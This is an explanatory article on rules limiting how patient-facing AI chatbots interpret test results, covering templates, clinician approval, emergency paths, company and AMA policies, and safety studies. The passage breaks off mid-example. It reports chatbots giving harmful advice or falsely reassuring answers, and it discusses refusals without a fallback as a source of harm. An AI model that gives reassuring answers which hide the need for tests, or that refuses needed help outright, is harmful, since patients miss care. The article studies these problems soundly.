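# Limits on clinical interpretation by AI: approved templates, human approval of care-plan changes and emergency paths

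## What patient-facing AI systems do and why some clinical tasks need a licence

Limits on clinical interpretation by AI are rules about which medical tasks a conversational AI system may do for a patient by itself and which need a clinician (a doctor, nurse, pharmacist or other licensed health worker). They apply to patient-facing systems, which are used by patients rather than clinicians. Clinical interpretation means saying what a symptom, test result or record means for a particular person. For example, a chatbot is interpreting when it tells a user that her potassium is high because of her blood pressure tablets, but not when it explains what potassium does in the body.

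Some of these rules confine interpretation to approved templates, which are messages that clinicians write and approve in advance. Each template has set conditions for its use and blanks that software fills from the patient's record. Other rules require human approval before any change to a care plan, the recorded set of treatments, doses, tests, goals and follow-up for a patient. Others set an emergency path, the fixed steps a system must take when a conversation suggests immediate danger. Developers, clinics and lawmakers can all impose such limits, which sometimes differ.

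### The technology and the setting

A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict which words come next. Further training turns it into a chatbot that answers questions and follows instructions. The model writes each reply anew, even when the chatbot first searches the web or reads a medical record, so two patients who ask the same thing may get different wording and sometimes different content. Older symptom checkers instead took the user through a fixed tree of questions to one of a fixed set of endings, and a clinician could read every ending before the product went live.

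An electronic health record is the file that a hospital or practice keeps on a patient, with diagnoses, medicines and doses, allergies, test results and visit notes. Someone who goes to several clinics may have several records, and these may not match. A patient portal is a website or app where the patient sees part of the record, books visits and writes to the clinic. Many portals post a test result as soon as the laboratory releases it, which can be before the clinician who ordered the test has seen it.

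Triage is sorting patients by urgency. A nurse on a telephone advice line triages callers by deciding whether each one needs an ambulance, a doctor that day, a routine appointment or just rest at home. The nurse listens for red flags, which are symptoms or findings that call for urgent assessment, such as chest pain that spreads to the arm. Undertriage is advising less urgent care than the patient needs, and overtriage is advising more. A chatbot that tells someone to "see a doctor if it gets worse" is also doing triage, even if its maker doesn't call it that.

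### General chatbots, connected chatbots and clinic systems

General chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude start out knowing nothing about a user's health except what the user types or uploads. In a national poll in February and March 2026, KFF (2026), a US health policy research organization, found that 41% of people who had used AI for health questions, or 13% of all US adults, had given a chatbot personal medical information such as test results or doctor's notes.

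Other chatbots connect directly to patients' medical records. The largest example is OpenAI's ChatGPT Health, now called Health in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* describes a separate space inside ChatGPT with its own privacy protections, first offered in January 2026 to a small group of early users, with a waiting list for others. The service obtained medical records through b.well, a company that gathers health data from many providers. Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026) noted that Google had announced a partnership with b.well a few months earlier.

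OpenAI reported in *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) that early users had more than 70% of their health conversations outside the separate space, since health questions tend to come up during other tasks, like planning meals. So when the company began opening the product to all US users aged 18 and over, on free and paid plans, on 23 July 2026, it let ChatGPT use the connected information in any conversation. Users can connect Apple Health, the records of supported US hospital systems, the primary-care chain One Medical and the lab-testing company Function Health.

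When a user has connected their medical record, ChatGPT can compare a new result with earlier ones or summarize what has changed since the last appointment. According to the help page *Health in ChatGPT* (2026), users can select a lab result in the Health tab to see what it means and how it has changed over time, without typing a question. ChatGPT may also send unprompted updates, for instance when new medical records arrive, so a patient could hear about a blood test from ChatGPT before hearing from the doctor who ordered it.

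OpenAI states that Health is not intended for diagnosis or treatment, and it tells users with urgent symptoms to get professional help immediately. ChatGPT cannot edit a provider's records or write anything to Apple Health. If a user reports having stopped a medicine, ChatGPT updates only its own profile of the user. Permission to read the record has become looser since the launch. In July, ChatGPT asked by default before it used connected data. Since September, new connections have defaulted to "Allow low-risk actions", one step above "Allow read actions", so ChatGPT presumably no longer asks before reading a record unless the user changes the setting.

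Ubergizmo's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Health To Mac, Android, And More Platforms* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced a further expansion of ChatGPT Health at the start of November, without a release date. Until then, the product had run only on the web, iPhone and iPad. *ChatGPT Health Comes to Android* (Faisal, 2026) reported that OpenAI extended it to Android, the desktop app and Dots, the company's proactive assistant, in release notes of 19 November. Proactive updates predate this release, but Dots can go further by using connected health data to offer reminders and suggestions. The service is still available only in the United States.

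Hundreds of physicians have helped OpenAI write test scenarios and standards for grading the answers, and physicians tested the product with connected data before release. This work is finished before a patient asks a question. The reply goes straight to the patient, and no clinician at OpenAI is responsible for that patient's care.

In a clinic-run system, a hospital or practice puts the AI on its own portal or telephone line, under its own clinicians. The system might book visits, take requests for repeat prescriptions, draft answers to patients' messages or check on people after an operation. It may use the same underlying model as a consumer chatbot, but the clinic decides what it may answer and has staff who already know the patient. The clinic can require sign-off, which is a named clinician's recorded approval of an output or action before it takes effect. It can also arrange escalation,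 which means passing a case from the AI system to a human who can act on it. A general chatbot has nobody to pass the case to, so it can at most decline part of the question and tell the user where to go.

OpenAI does not offer Health in ChatGPT for clinical use and, for that product, will not sign the contract that US health privacy law requires when a company handles patient data for a hospital or insurer. It has separate products for clinical use, ChatGPT for Healthcare and ChatGPT for Clinicians.

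### How many people ask

OpenAI said in January 2026 that 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT health questions, and in July it said more than 300 million did, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. This broad count includes people who want a healthier routine as well as people with a worrying scan.

HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information* (2026) reports a West Health-Gallup survey of more than 5,500 US adults in the last three months of 2025, in which one in four used AI tools or chatbots for health information. KFF's March poll found that 32% had done so in the past year. The two surveys differ in method and wording, so the higher figure is not evidence of growth. In a cleaner comparison, the poll that KFF (2026) published in June found that 29% of adults were using AI for health information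 at least once a month, up from 17% two years before. *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps*, from the research organization NORC, also found a rise over one year, largest among first-time users and people aged 45 and older.

The kind of help people seek from AI matters more to the question of limits than the number of people seeking it. In the March KFF poll, 27% of all adults had used AI in the past year to look up symptoms or general information about a condition, 19% to get an explanation of tests, lab results or diagnoses, and 19% to understand and compare treatments. About 16% had used it to help decide whether to seek care at all, which is triage. The Pew Research Center found the same mixture in August. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026) lists making one's own diagnosis and learning more about lab results among the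 reasons people give.

KFF's respondents most often gave speed as a reason for asking a chatbot, and 65% of users called it a major reason. For 28%, a major reason was that they received test results before they could discuss them with a provider. About a fifth cited the cost of seeing a provider. Nearly as many had no regular provider or could not get an appointment, a share that rose to 38% among users under 30. Of those who asked about their physical health, 58% said they later followed up with a doctor or other provider. Many of the others probably had questions that didn't need a doctor, but those who did need one may have received only the chatbot's answer.

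### What a licence does

A medical licence is the state's permission to diagnose and treat people. In the United States each state's medical board grants it, and in the United Kingdom the General Medical Council does. Every US state makes it an offence to practise medicine without one. Licences exist because patients find it hard to judge medical skill for themselves. A patient who gets the wrong diagnosis usually cannot tell at the time, and the harm may be permanent by the time she finds out.

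As a partial check on competence, the state requires doctors to earn a medical degree, pass examinations and work under supervision before practising alone. Once they are licensed, their work carries their name, so a pharmacist who doubts a prescription can ring the person who signed it. If a doctor practises badly, the board can investigate, restrict what the doctor may do, or take the licence away. A patient who suffers harm can sue, and the court will compare what the doctor did with what a competent colleague would have done.

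Licensing laws mainly cover individualized medical advice, roughly a diagnosis or recommendation tailored to one person, and acting on that advice. An unlicensed person can still write a medical encyclopaedia. Nurses and pharmacists can do some of the licensed work within the scope of their own licences, and a doctor can authorize some decisions in advance. Under a standing order, for example, nurses may give a flu vaccine to any adult who meets written criteria, without a separate order for each one. The doctor makes the judgement once for a defined group and signs the order, and an approved template applies the same idea to a message.

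A language model fits poorly into medical licensing because, although it can pass medical examinations, it has no licence that a board could suspend and no career to lose. People can sue the company that makes it, and some have, but a company that sells a general product has not accepted responsibility for a patient's care as a doctor does. Requiring a clinician to approve certain tasks makes a licensed person responsible for them.

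### One abnormal blood test

An imaginary patient, a 58-year-old woman, takes lisinopril for high blood pressure. On Friday evening, a routine blood test result appears in her portal. It shows a potassium level of 5.8, marked in red because the laboratory's normal range stops at 5.1. Her doctor has gone home. She opens a chat window and asks what to do.

The system could offer to book an appointment, which is clerical work and needs no licence. But if the next free slot is three weeks away, simply offering it implies that the result can wait that long, even though nobody qualified has decided that it can.

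The AI system could explain what potassium is, what a normal range is and why laboratories mark results outside it. All of this would be true for any reader, and a leaflet could provide the same information.

Interpreting her own number is harder. Lisinopril, failing kidneys and salt substitutes made of potassium chloride can all raise potassium. The result may also be falsely high, because red blood cells sometimes break open in the tube on the way to the laboratory and release potassium into the sample. Telling these causes apart takes her earlier kidney tests, some questions and often a second blood sample. Under the template limit, her clinic might have an approved message for mildly raised potassium in adults who report no symptoms and whose last kidney test was normal. The system would check those conditions, fill in her value and the date, and send the clinic's wording about a repeat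 test and the symptoms to watch for. If her last kidney test was abnormal, the system would send her case to a clinician instead. ChatGPT Health has no such step, and the model writes its own explanation of the result.

A patient might ask whether to repeat a test tomorrow or give up a salt substitute. An answer tailored to her is individualized medical advice. In a clinic-run system, a nurse or doctor could approve a drafted reply before she sees it.

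Next she asks whether to skip tonight's tablet. Skipping it would change her care plan, so the second limit applies. Staying on lisinopril may raise her potassium further, while stopping it may let her blood pressure rise. The system can collect the facts and send a proposal to a clinician, who decides. Blocking the software from editing her record would not be enough to enforce this limit, because a patient who reads "stop the lisinopril" can stop taking it that night while the clinic's medicine list still shows the old dose.

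At half past ten she writes that her legs feel weak and her heart is fluttering. High potassium can disturb heart rhythm, so with this result on file both symptoms are red flags. The emergency path now overrides the rest of the conversation, and the system stops discussing causes and tells her to call 911. If the clinic has someone on duty, the system brings that person in and passes on the potassium result and her message. The other limits make the system wait for a clinician, but here it has to act before one has looked at the case.

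## Where general information ends and clinical interpretation begins

A limit on clinical interpretation works only if a programmer, a nurse and a medical board would all draw the line in the same place. Google researchers had to put that line into words when they built a version of AMIE, an experimental system that takes a patient's history by text chat and leaves the diagnosis and plan to a doctor. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, define individualized medical advice as either of two things:

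- **A diagnosis.** The patient hears a specific diagnosis that fits their own situation and rests on an interpretation of their symptoms, medical history or test results.
- **A recommendation for management.** The patient hears a suggested treatment plan, medicine, lifestyle change, test, referral or other intervention that fits their particular needs and health goals.

Both parts depend on whether a statement is tailored to the person. "People with high blood pressure should eat less salt" is general information, while "with your readings, you should eat less salt" is advice. The second part covers more than many people would expect, including telling someone to walk more or to have a test repeated.

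The first part of the definition misses statements that interpret a patient's results without making a new diagnosis or recommending anything, such as "Your diabetes is well controlled." It also misses "This is nothing to worry about", even though a patient may cancel an appointment because of it. A cautious reader would count both as diagnoses, but a developer who wants software to catch them should add them to the definition explicitly.

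In Google's system, a separate component called a guardrail checks each of the model's replies before the patient sees it. If it finds individualized advice, it rewrites the reply, up to three times per turn. The guardrail's instructions contain the definition of individualized advice and numerous examples, and Google's team tuned these instructions on older conversations that medical students had labelled. Primary care doctors also had trouble avoiding individualized advice. They gave some in 28% of their test consultations despite instructions to give none.

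### One HbA1c result in four steps

A 52-year-old man opens his patient portal and sees an HbA1c of 6.8% next to a normal range of 4.0 to 5.6%. A reply to him could go through four steps.

1. **What the test measures.** HbA1c is the percentage of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells, that has glucose attached to it. Red cells live for about three months, so the figure reflects average blood glucose over roughly that time. This is true for every reader and is general information.

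2. **Whether the value lies outside the printed range.** It does, because 6.8 is more than 5.6. The statement is about his own result, but it takes no clinical judgement, and the laboratory has usually marked the value already. The risk lies in adding to it. "Above the laboratory's range" repeats the mark, while "slightly high" also tells him how much to worry.

3. **What it means for this person.** Doctors diagnose diabetes from 6.5% upwards, so for a man with no earlier diagnosis the result points to diabetes. If he has no symptoms, they normally want a second abnormal test before they say so. For a woman who has taken tablets for type 2 diabetes for ten years, 6.8% may be good news, since many such patients aim for less than 7%. For a frail man of 84 on insulin it may be too low, because tight control can bring dangerous drops in blood glucose. Iron deficiency can push the figure up, and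 a recent blood transfusion can make it unreliable. Choosing between these readings is clinical interpretation.

4. **What to do about it.** He might need a repeat test, a change of diet or metformin, the usual first medicine for type 2 diabetes. The 84-year-old might need less insulin. Any of these, addressed to one patient, falls under the second part of Google's definition.

A system can also imply the third step without stating it. The sentence "Doctors diagnose diabetes when two tests are at 6.5% or above" could appear in any leaflet, but when it comes right after "your result is 6.8%", the man will take it to mean that he probably has diabetes. Google's definition, read literally, allows this because no sentence in the reply is tailored to him. A clinic could accept that and let patients draw their own conclusions, or it could treat any diagnostic threshold shown beside a patient's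 own value as interpretation and have a clinician approve the message.

Some doctors instead draw the line by risk. Lin, in *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, a blog post for the American Academy of Family Physicians, relays a list of low-stakes uses in which chatbots can help. A patient might ask one to explain medical terms in plain words, suggest possible causes of a symptom, summarize a study or a test result, or draft questions for the doctor. Two of these uses fit Google's definition poorly. A list of possible causes for one person's symptoms is close to what doctors call a differential diagnosis, and a summary of someone's test results has to put some results ahead of others.

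### What a written limit has to contain

A definition sorts replies into two piles, but staff and software also need to know what happens to a reply in the second pile. A usable limit has six parts, which a clinic might fill in like this for the HbA1c result:

| Part | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The act under restriction | Telling a patient what an HbA1c value means for them |
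| Trigger | The event that brings the rule into play | The patient asks about an HbA1c value, whether it is in the record or typed into the chat |
| Permitted reply | What the system may send without approval | What the test measures, the value, the printed range and when a clinician will answer |
| Approver | Who may release more than that | The doctor who ordered the test, or the diabetes nurse on duty |
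| Fallback | What happens if the approver does not respond | After one working day the question goes to the duty doctor, and the system tells the patient so |
| Record | What the clinic keeps for later checks | The question, the draft, the data behind it, the approver's name, the time and any edits |

Leaving out part of a limit has practical effects. If the trigger covers only results in the record, a patient can get round the limit by typing the number in. Without a fallback, the limit becomes a refusal every weekend. A general chatbot has no approver, so whoever writes its limits can only allow or refuse a reply.

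### Company policies

OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies prohibit the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" without "appropriate involvement by a licensed professional", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*. The restricted task corresponds roughly to the third and fourth steps of the HbA1c example, and the licensed professional is a kind of approver.

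However, the clause restricts users, not the model. *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, a client note from the law firm Baker Donelson, explained that people could still ask ChatGPT for medical advice and that the new wording was essentially an attempt to limit liability. A company that sold ChatGPT's diagnoses to patients without involving a doctor would break the policy, but the man with the HbA1c of 6.8% can ask ChatGPT what his result means, or select it in the Health tab, and get an answer.

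Anthropic's September 2025 usage policy treats medical guidance as a high-risk use. A business that offers it to consumers through Claude must have a qualified professional review the content before it goes out, and must disclose that AI was involved. General wellness advice, such as advice on sleep or exercise, is exempt. This is closer to a usable limit than OpenAI's clause because it specifies when the review must happen as well as who must do it. However, the rule applies only to businesses that pass Claude's answers on to others, so someone who asks Claude directly for medical guidance gets a reply that no professional has reviewed.

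### The American Medical Association and Public Citizen

The American Medical Association (AMA) adopted new policies on AI at its annual meeting in June 2026. Their general principle is that AI is an assistive tool, not an autonomous decision-maker. The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, called for "meaningful physician oversight", but the announcement does not define the phrase. The policies mainly concern software that advises doctors and software that insurers use to decide on coverage. They cover patient-facing systems only through the general principle.

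A more specifically worded resolution from the same meeting commits the AMA to seek laws under which AI tools must "be used at the direction of the treating physician", according to Awesome Capital's blog post *AMA Adopts Policy Pushing Back on AI Creep in Medicine* (2026). The idea came from Texas, where the state medical association opposes using AI as an independent tool for diagnosis or prescribing, or as a substitute for a physician in managing care, according to its *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*. The resolution's wording suits a hospital, but someone asking a chatbot at home has no treating physician directing it. A literal reading would therefore forbid most of what consumer chatbots do with health questions, while a lenient one would exclude these chatbots altogether.

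In *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), a framework from August, the AMA accepts that AI will become more capable and more embedded in care, and sets out the responsibilities that physicians should keep. In another policy, the AMA distinguished AI, as a tool that supports care, from the practice of medicine. When it announced the policy, it advised against calling AI "doctor", and it titled its article on the boundaries "Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI".

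The American Medical Association's October framework covers agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out a series of actions with little supervision. According to Bruce (2026) in *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence*, a report for Becker's Hospital Review, the framework requires AI to earn clinical authority through evidence and offers four questions to guide decisions on liability and licensure.

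The principle and the June resolution differ on whether evidence can change the written limits. If the treating physician must always direct the tool, the limit stays fixed whatever the test results, whereas tying authority to evidence lets the limit change one task at a time. A system might be allowed to send HbA1c explanations after a good trial and still have no authority over insulin doses. Someone then has to write down what evidence each task requires and who judges it, or every vendor will claim to have enough.

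Public Citizen (2026), a US consumer advocacy group, wrote with ten other organizations to the Federation of State Medical Boards on 30 July. Their immediate target was a Utah pilot in which AI renews prescriptions, but they proposed five principles for AI in clinical settings generally:

- AI must not perform acts that amount to practising medicine without clear physician accountability. Diagnosis, treatment recommendations, and starting, renewing or changing a prescription should all remain attributable to a licensed clinician.
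- Physician oversight must be "substantive, not symbolic", with documentation of when clinicians intervene, override or reject what the AI produces.
- Patients must learn when AI is involved in a clinical recommendation and how far a physician has reviewed it, without marketing that hints at a licence.
- Each AI-assisted clinical interaction should leave an accessible record of what information the system relied on, what it recommended and how a clinician responded.
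- Medical boards should coordinate with federal regulators where the software may count as a medical device.

Public Citizen's text is the most precise of these texts about the task and the record. It gives little guidance on what a system may tell a patient while a review is pending, or on what should happen when no clinician is free to review.

### Why "solely" and "meaningful review" fail

A rule that forbids diagnoses based "solely" on AI output permits them if a human contributes anything at all. Suppose a clinic's system drafts the message "your result shows type 2 diabetes", and a nurse looks at it for three seconds and presses Send. The clinic has kept the rule because a nurse took part. One could even argue that the rule never applied, since a human technician ran the blood test.

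"Meaningful review" is a stricter requirement, but it doesn't specify what the clinician must check. If the diagnosis is wrong because the patient was iron deficient, the clinic will point out that the doctor had the record open. The patient will reply that any meaningful review would have included the blood count. Both can claim to be reading the rule correctly. Public Citizen's first principle has the same weakness, since it relies on a clinician who "meaningfully reviews patient-specific circumstances".

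"Human in the loop" has lost much of its meaning through overuse. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails*, an online text on AI in healthcare, calls it a compliance phrase that appears in policies and vendor contracts. The term doesn't specify which human is involved, at what point, or what power they have to stop the message.

A better rule specifies what the doctor must do before approving a message. For an HbA1c message, the doctor would open the blood count, the medicine list and the previous HbA1c, and record whether the patient already has a diagnosis of diabetes. Software can check that the doctor took these steps, but not whether the doctor read the pages. According to the Texas Medical Association, the Texas law on insurers requires an appropriately qualified human reviewer to make any determination that care is not medically necessary.

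The override records that Public Citizen demands would also help, but a low override rate is hard to interpret. A doctor who rejects one draft in a hundred may be approving drafts unread or may be supervising a very good system. A clinic could distinguish the two by adding drafts with known errors to the queue, with safeguards to keep them from reaching patients, and counting how many the doctor catches.

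### The case for strict limits

In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) provide the main evidence on how often AI recommendations could do harm. They built 100 cases across 10 specialties from electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist for advice about a patient. For these cases they listed 4,249 actions a doctor might plausibly take, such as ordering a scan, starting a drug or warning the patient about a symptom.

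Three board-certified physicians independently rated each action on a nine-point scale, which ran from actions that would cause severe harm if carried out to actions that would cause severe harm if omitted. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe. An automated grader then compared each AI system's free-text plan with the rated actions. The grader agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another.

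The main analysis in the July 2026 version of the study covered 20 general models and four clinical tools, which look up medical references and base their answers on them. Klaus and MacCarthy (2026) reproduce the rate for each system in *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them*. The table shows a selection of these rates.

| System | Cases with potential for severe harm |
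|---|---|
| AMBOSS LiSA (clinical tool) | 2.9% |
| Doximity Ask (clinical tool) | 4.8% |
| OpenEvidence (clinical tool) | 5.1% |
| Glass Health (clinical tool) | 5.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 13.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 19.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 20.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 24.6% |
| Taking no action at all | 37% |

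The differences among the four clinical tools were not statistically significant. A newer model was not always safer, as the two Gemini models show, though these are single estimates with some uncertainty.

In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma wanted to continue the immunotherapy drug nivolumab after a severe reaction to an infusion. GPT-5.5 advised holding the next dose, contacting her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised continuing with a slower infusion, after giving other drugs to dampen the reaction.

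Omissions were more common than bad advice of that kind, making up more than 80% of severe errors across the systems. An answer to the man with the HbA1c of 6.8% might describe diabetes correctly but never mention that he needs a second test. Patients have no way to notice such an omission, though they can look up a statement that seems wrong. Every system also did worse when the researchers changed details that should not have affected the advice. Both findings support using approved templates, which always include the essential items and keep the same wording however the patient describes the problem.

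The study used puzzling cases that primary care doctors had sent to specialists, and Wu and colleagues warn against reading its rates as real-world event rates. Klaus and MacCarthy therefore go too far when they take it to mean that GPT-5.5 gives potentially dangerous answers to almost one in ten health questions. The study's grader was also strict, and often counted advice as omitted when a reply implied it without stating it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a physician-led evaluation that found 5% to 13% of chatbot answers to actual patients' questions unsafe. That range overlaps with the rates for the better general models in NOHARM, although the two studies measured different things.

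In NOHARM, a doctor had already picked out the relevant facts. Patients have to do this themselves. A trial led by the University of Oxford, published in Nature Medicine on 9 February 2026, tested how well they do it. The researchers and a group of doctors wrote 10 scenarios, from a common cold to a life-threatening bleed in the brain. The trial used the models GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, according to The Express Tribune's *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients*.

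The trial randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults either to use one of the chatbots or to use whatever source they normally would, typically a search engine. When given the full scenarios directly, the models named the right condition 95% of the time and the right course of action 56% of the time. When participants talked to the chatbots, the figures fell to 34% and 44%, no better than in the control group. According to Lin, this was because participants often left out facts that the diagnosis depended on, and because small changes in wording or emphasis often led to very different advice.

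Adam Mahdi, who runs the Oxford laboratory behind the study, told Science News in *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* that AI has the medical knowledge but people struggle to get useful advice from it. This is a good reason not to base limits on a model's exam scores. However, the three models are now old, and the participants were acting out an illness they didn't have. A newer system that asks better questions, or that can read the patient's record, might turn more of its medical knowledge into useful advice. The control group's result also weakens the case for strict limits, because people whom a chatbot turns away may use a search engine instead and do no better.

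### The case for looser limits

The argument from access is that people without a clinician may get no reply at all if a doctor must approve it. This group includes people in KFF's March poll who turned to AI because of cost or because they could not get an appointment. Wu and colleagues make a similar point about specialists, who are hard to reach in many places, and argue that anyone judging AI advice should ask what it is being compared with.

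NOHARM compared the AI systems with a hypothetical doctor who did nothing in any of the 100 cases. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of them, a higher rate than for any AI system in the study. This is the nearest NOHARM comes to measuring the harm of refusing to answer. A refusal is also an omission, and omissions were the main source of severe harm in the study. If a chatbot tells the man with the HbA1c of 6.8% only that it cannot discuss test results, he does not learn that he needs a second test.

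The 37% overstates the harm of a well-built limit. When a clinic holds back a reply until a nurse has seen it, the patient still gets an answer, and the harm depends on how late it arrives. Waiting until Monday makes little difference to a man with an HbA1c of 6.8% who feels well, but it could be dangerous for a woman with a potassium of 5.8 and a fluttering heart. The figure is a much better fit for a refusal with no fallback, which is the only kind a general chatbot can give unless the patient finds a clinician.

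Access to AI advice can also reduce people's contact with providers. Klaus and MacCarthy cite a West Health-Gallup survey in which 14% of respondents said that AI advice had led them, within the past 30 days, to skip a provider visit they would otherwise have made. Some of those visits were probably unnecessary, but others may have been the only chance for a provider to notice what the chatbot had left out.

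The strongest argument for loosening these limits is the comparison between AI and clinicians. Medical Economics (2026) mentions an essay suggesting that AI might be ready to outperform physicians on at least five clinical tasks, including gathering information from patients, diagnosing and selecting tests. Wu and colleagues gave 101 US generalist physicians six NOHARM cases each, two with conventional resources only, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any resources they chose. Access to AI improved the physicians' plans, but physicians with AI still scored lower than many AI systems did alone.

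The physicians who used GPT-5.4 often left its good suggestions out of their plans, and they averaged fewer than two exchanges with it per case. If they had added all of its suggestions, the combined plans would have scored higher than both the plans they actually wrote and the model's own, because the physicians and the model made different mistakes. So a clinician who approves AI drafts can add something the model missed, but can also remove something the patient needed. A strict limit rests on the assumption that clinicians make helpful additions more often than harmful deletions, which a clinic would have to check for each task.

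A model, as well as a human, can check a reply. In another part of the study, one model reviewed or combined the plans of others, which reduced potential harm when the final reviewer was a strong model. Mixing models from different companies worked better than having a model review its own work. Some other combinations gave no improvement.

In all of these comparisons, the physicians and the models worked from a written case, and the researchers had added missing details where the specialists needed them. No patient described symptoms in their own words. Such cases are far more like a laboratory result with a complete record than a conversation that begins "I've been feeling odd since Tuesday". The NOHARM results therefore support looser limits mainly for replies that draw on a good record. The Oxford trial is the better guide for replies that depend on what the patient happens to mention.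 In that trial, the models' knowledge did not help people choose better than a search engine did.

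## Approved templates for explaining test results

Laboratory results suit templates better than most medical questions do, because the software already has the number and usually the patient's record. US patients often see their results before a clinician has explained them, mainly because of a federal law.

### The US rule on releasing results

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 gives patients a right to prompt access to their electronic health information. Since 2021, federal rules under the Act have prohibited "information blocking", which includes withholding a finished test result without a recognized reason. To comply, many hospitals dropped the delay that had given clinicians time to read a worrying result and call the patient first.

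Patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville viewed about 830,000 test results in 2024, 69% of them before their clinicians did (Steitz, Guide and colleagues, 2025, *Patient-Friendly Test Results and Patient-Initiated Messaging Among Adult Outpatients*). Messages from patients to clinical teams have doubled since the rules took effect. *Patient Experiences With Online Laboratory Test Presentations From Access to Activation* (He, 2026), a review of 39 studies, describes a similar shift among 44,000 cancer patients, whose median time to open a result fell from 77 hours to 6.4 hours.

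Some states have brought back part of the delay. Since 1 September 2025, Texas has required a 72-hour hold on the electronic release of pathology or imaging reports that are reasonably likely to show cancer, and of tests that may reveal a genetic marker. The law firm Reed Smith describes the hold as a direct response to the federal rule. Kentucky's law sets the same hold for the same two kinds of result but lets the clinician release them sooner. Neither law covers an ordinary potassium result, which can still arrive on a Friday night.

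### How a template system works

A template system handles every result in the same order:

1. The software reads the test code, value, unit and reference range. The code separates tests with similar names, such as potassium in blood and potassium in urine. Units need the same care. An HbA1c of 6.8% is 51 in the units that British laboratories use, so the software has to convert the number or refuse it.
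2. It reads the patient details that the templates depend on, such as age, sex, pregnancy, diagnoses, medicines and earlier values of the same test.
3. It checks the conditions for use. Missing information counts as a failed condition, so a patient with no kidney test on file does not pass as someone with normal kidneys.
4. It selects the message whose conditions all hold. Each message has a version number, the names of the clinicians who approved it and a date for its next review.
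5. Ordinary code copies the value, date and range into the blanks. A language model might write 3.5 for 5.3, but a copying routine will not.
6. It logs the result, the data it used, the template version, the time of sending and whether the patient opened the message.
7. If no template fits, or if two do, it tells the patient that a clinician will reply and by when, and it puts the result in that clinician's queue.

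If doctors later find a mistake in version 4 of a message, the clinic can look up everyone who received it. The clinic also needs to know who never opened a message, since patients at Vanderbilt never viewed 18% of their results.

*Unsupervised Descriptive Phenotyping of Cardiometabolic Laboratory Patterns from a Routine Five-Analyte Panel* (Suleimenov, Assemov and colleagues, 2026) describes a working report generator for glucose and four measures of blood fats at a laboratory network in Kazakhstan. The software compares each value with a range for the patient's age and sex and assigns the whole set of results to one of four patterns. It has 13 templates for single abnormal values and eight rules for combinations. The rules are in a table that people can read without knowing the program, and anyone with the five values, the patient's age and sex, and the published tables can reproduce a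 report exactly.

Some of the information a template needs may be hard for software to read. Laboratories add comments when a poor sample makes a value uncertain, but *Preparing Laboratories for Interconnected Health Care*, a paper on electronic laboratory reports, found no electronic standard for storing or sending these comments. A system that reads only the value would miss a typed note that the red cells had broken open. The safest rule is to send any result with a free-text laboratory comment to a person instead of using the template.

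### Results that a template should not explain

Abnormal results are too common for a clinic to exclude them all, so the usual exclusions are narrower. At Vanderbilt, 64% of the results that patients viewed had an abnormal flag, and in the Kazakh data 83% of records had at least one.

Critical values are so far out of range that the patient may be in immediate danger. Somebody has to act within minutes or hours, and a portal message may sit unread.

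Results that suggest cancer often leave the diagnosis uncertain, and the patient's next questions depend on details that no template can anticipate. But answers that an AI writes without a template can also be inadequate. In *How Accurate Is AI?*, Ralla, Biernath and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-4o, Microsoft Copilot and Gemini 2.5 Pro ten questions from an imaginary patient whose scan had shown a suspicious kidney mass. Five urologists rated the answers and flagged 14% as potentially misleading or incomplete. When asked "Do I have cancer?", ChatGPT gave a reassuring reply that did not stress the need for further tests.

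If the system sends the holding message, which promises a call from a doctor, only when a biopsy looks bad, patients will soon learn that it means bad news. A clinic can avoid this by sending the same message for every biopsy, including the harmless ones.

Genetic results often give a probability instead of a definite finding, and they may also concern the patient's siblings and children. Laboratories reclassify gene variants as evidence accumulates, so a correct explanation may become wrong within months.

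Pregnancy changes which test results are normal. Creatinine, a waste product that doctors use to judge kidney function, usually falls, so a value in the ordinary adult range can be a warning sign in a pregnant woman. The record may not yet show that she is pregnant, so the system may need to ask.

A sharp change from the last value can be serious even when both values are normal. If creatinine rises from 0.6 to 1.1 mg/dL in a few days, many laboratories will flag neither result, but the patient may have a sudden kidney injury, or the laboratory may have mixed up two patients' samples. In either case, telling the patient "your result is normal" would be misleading, even though the value is within the normal range.

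### Potassium at 5.3 and at 6.4

Suppose a clinic has approved a template for mildly raised potassium, using conditions invented here for illustration. The template applies to adults with a value from 5.2 to 5.5 mmol/L who are not pregnant, take no medicine that raises potassium, had a normal kidney test within the past year and had a normal result on their previous potassium test. Before sending anything, the system also asks about weakness and palpitations, and it does not use the template if the patient reports either.

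A 45-year-old man has a result of 5.3. His previous value was 4.8, he feels well, and he meets every other condition. He receives this message:

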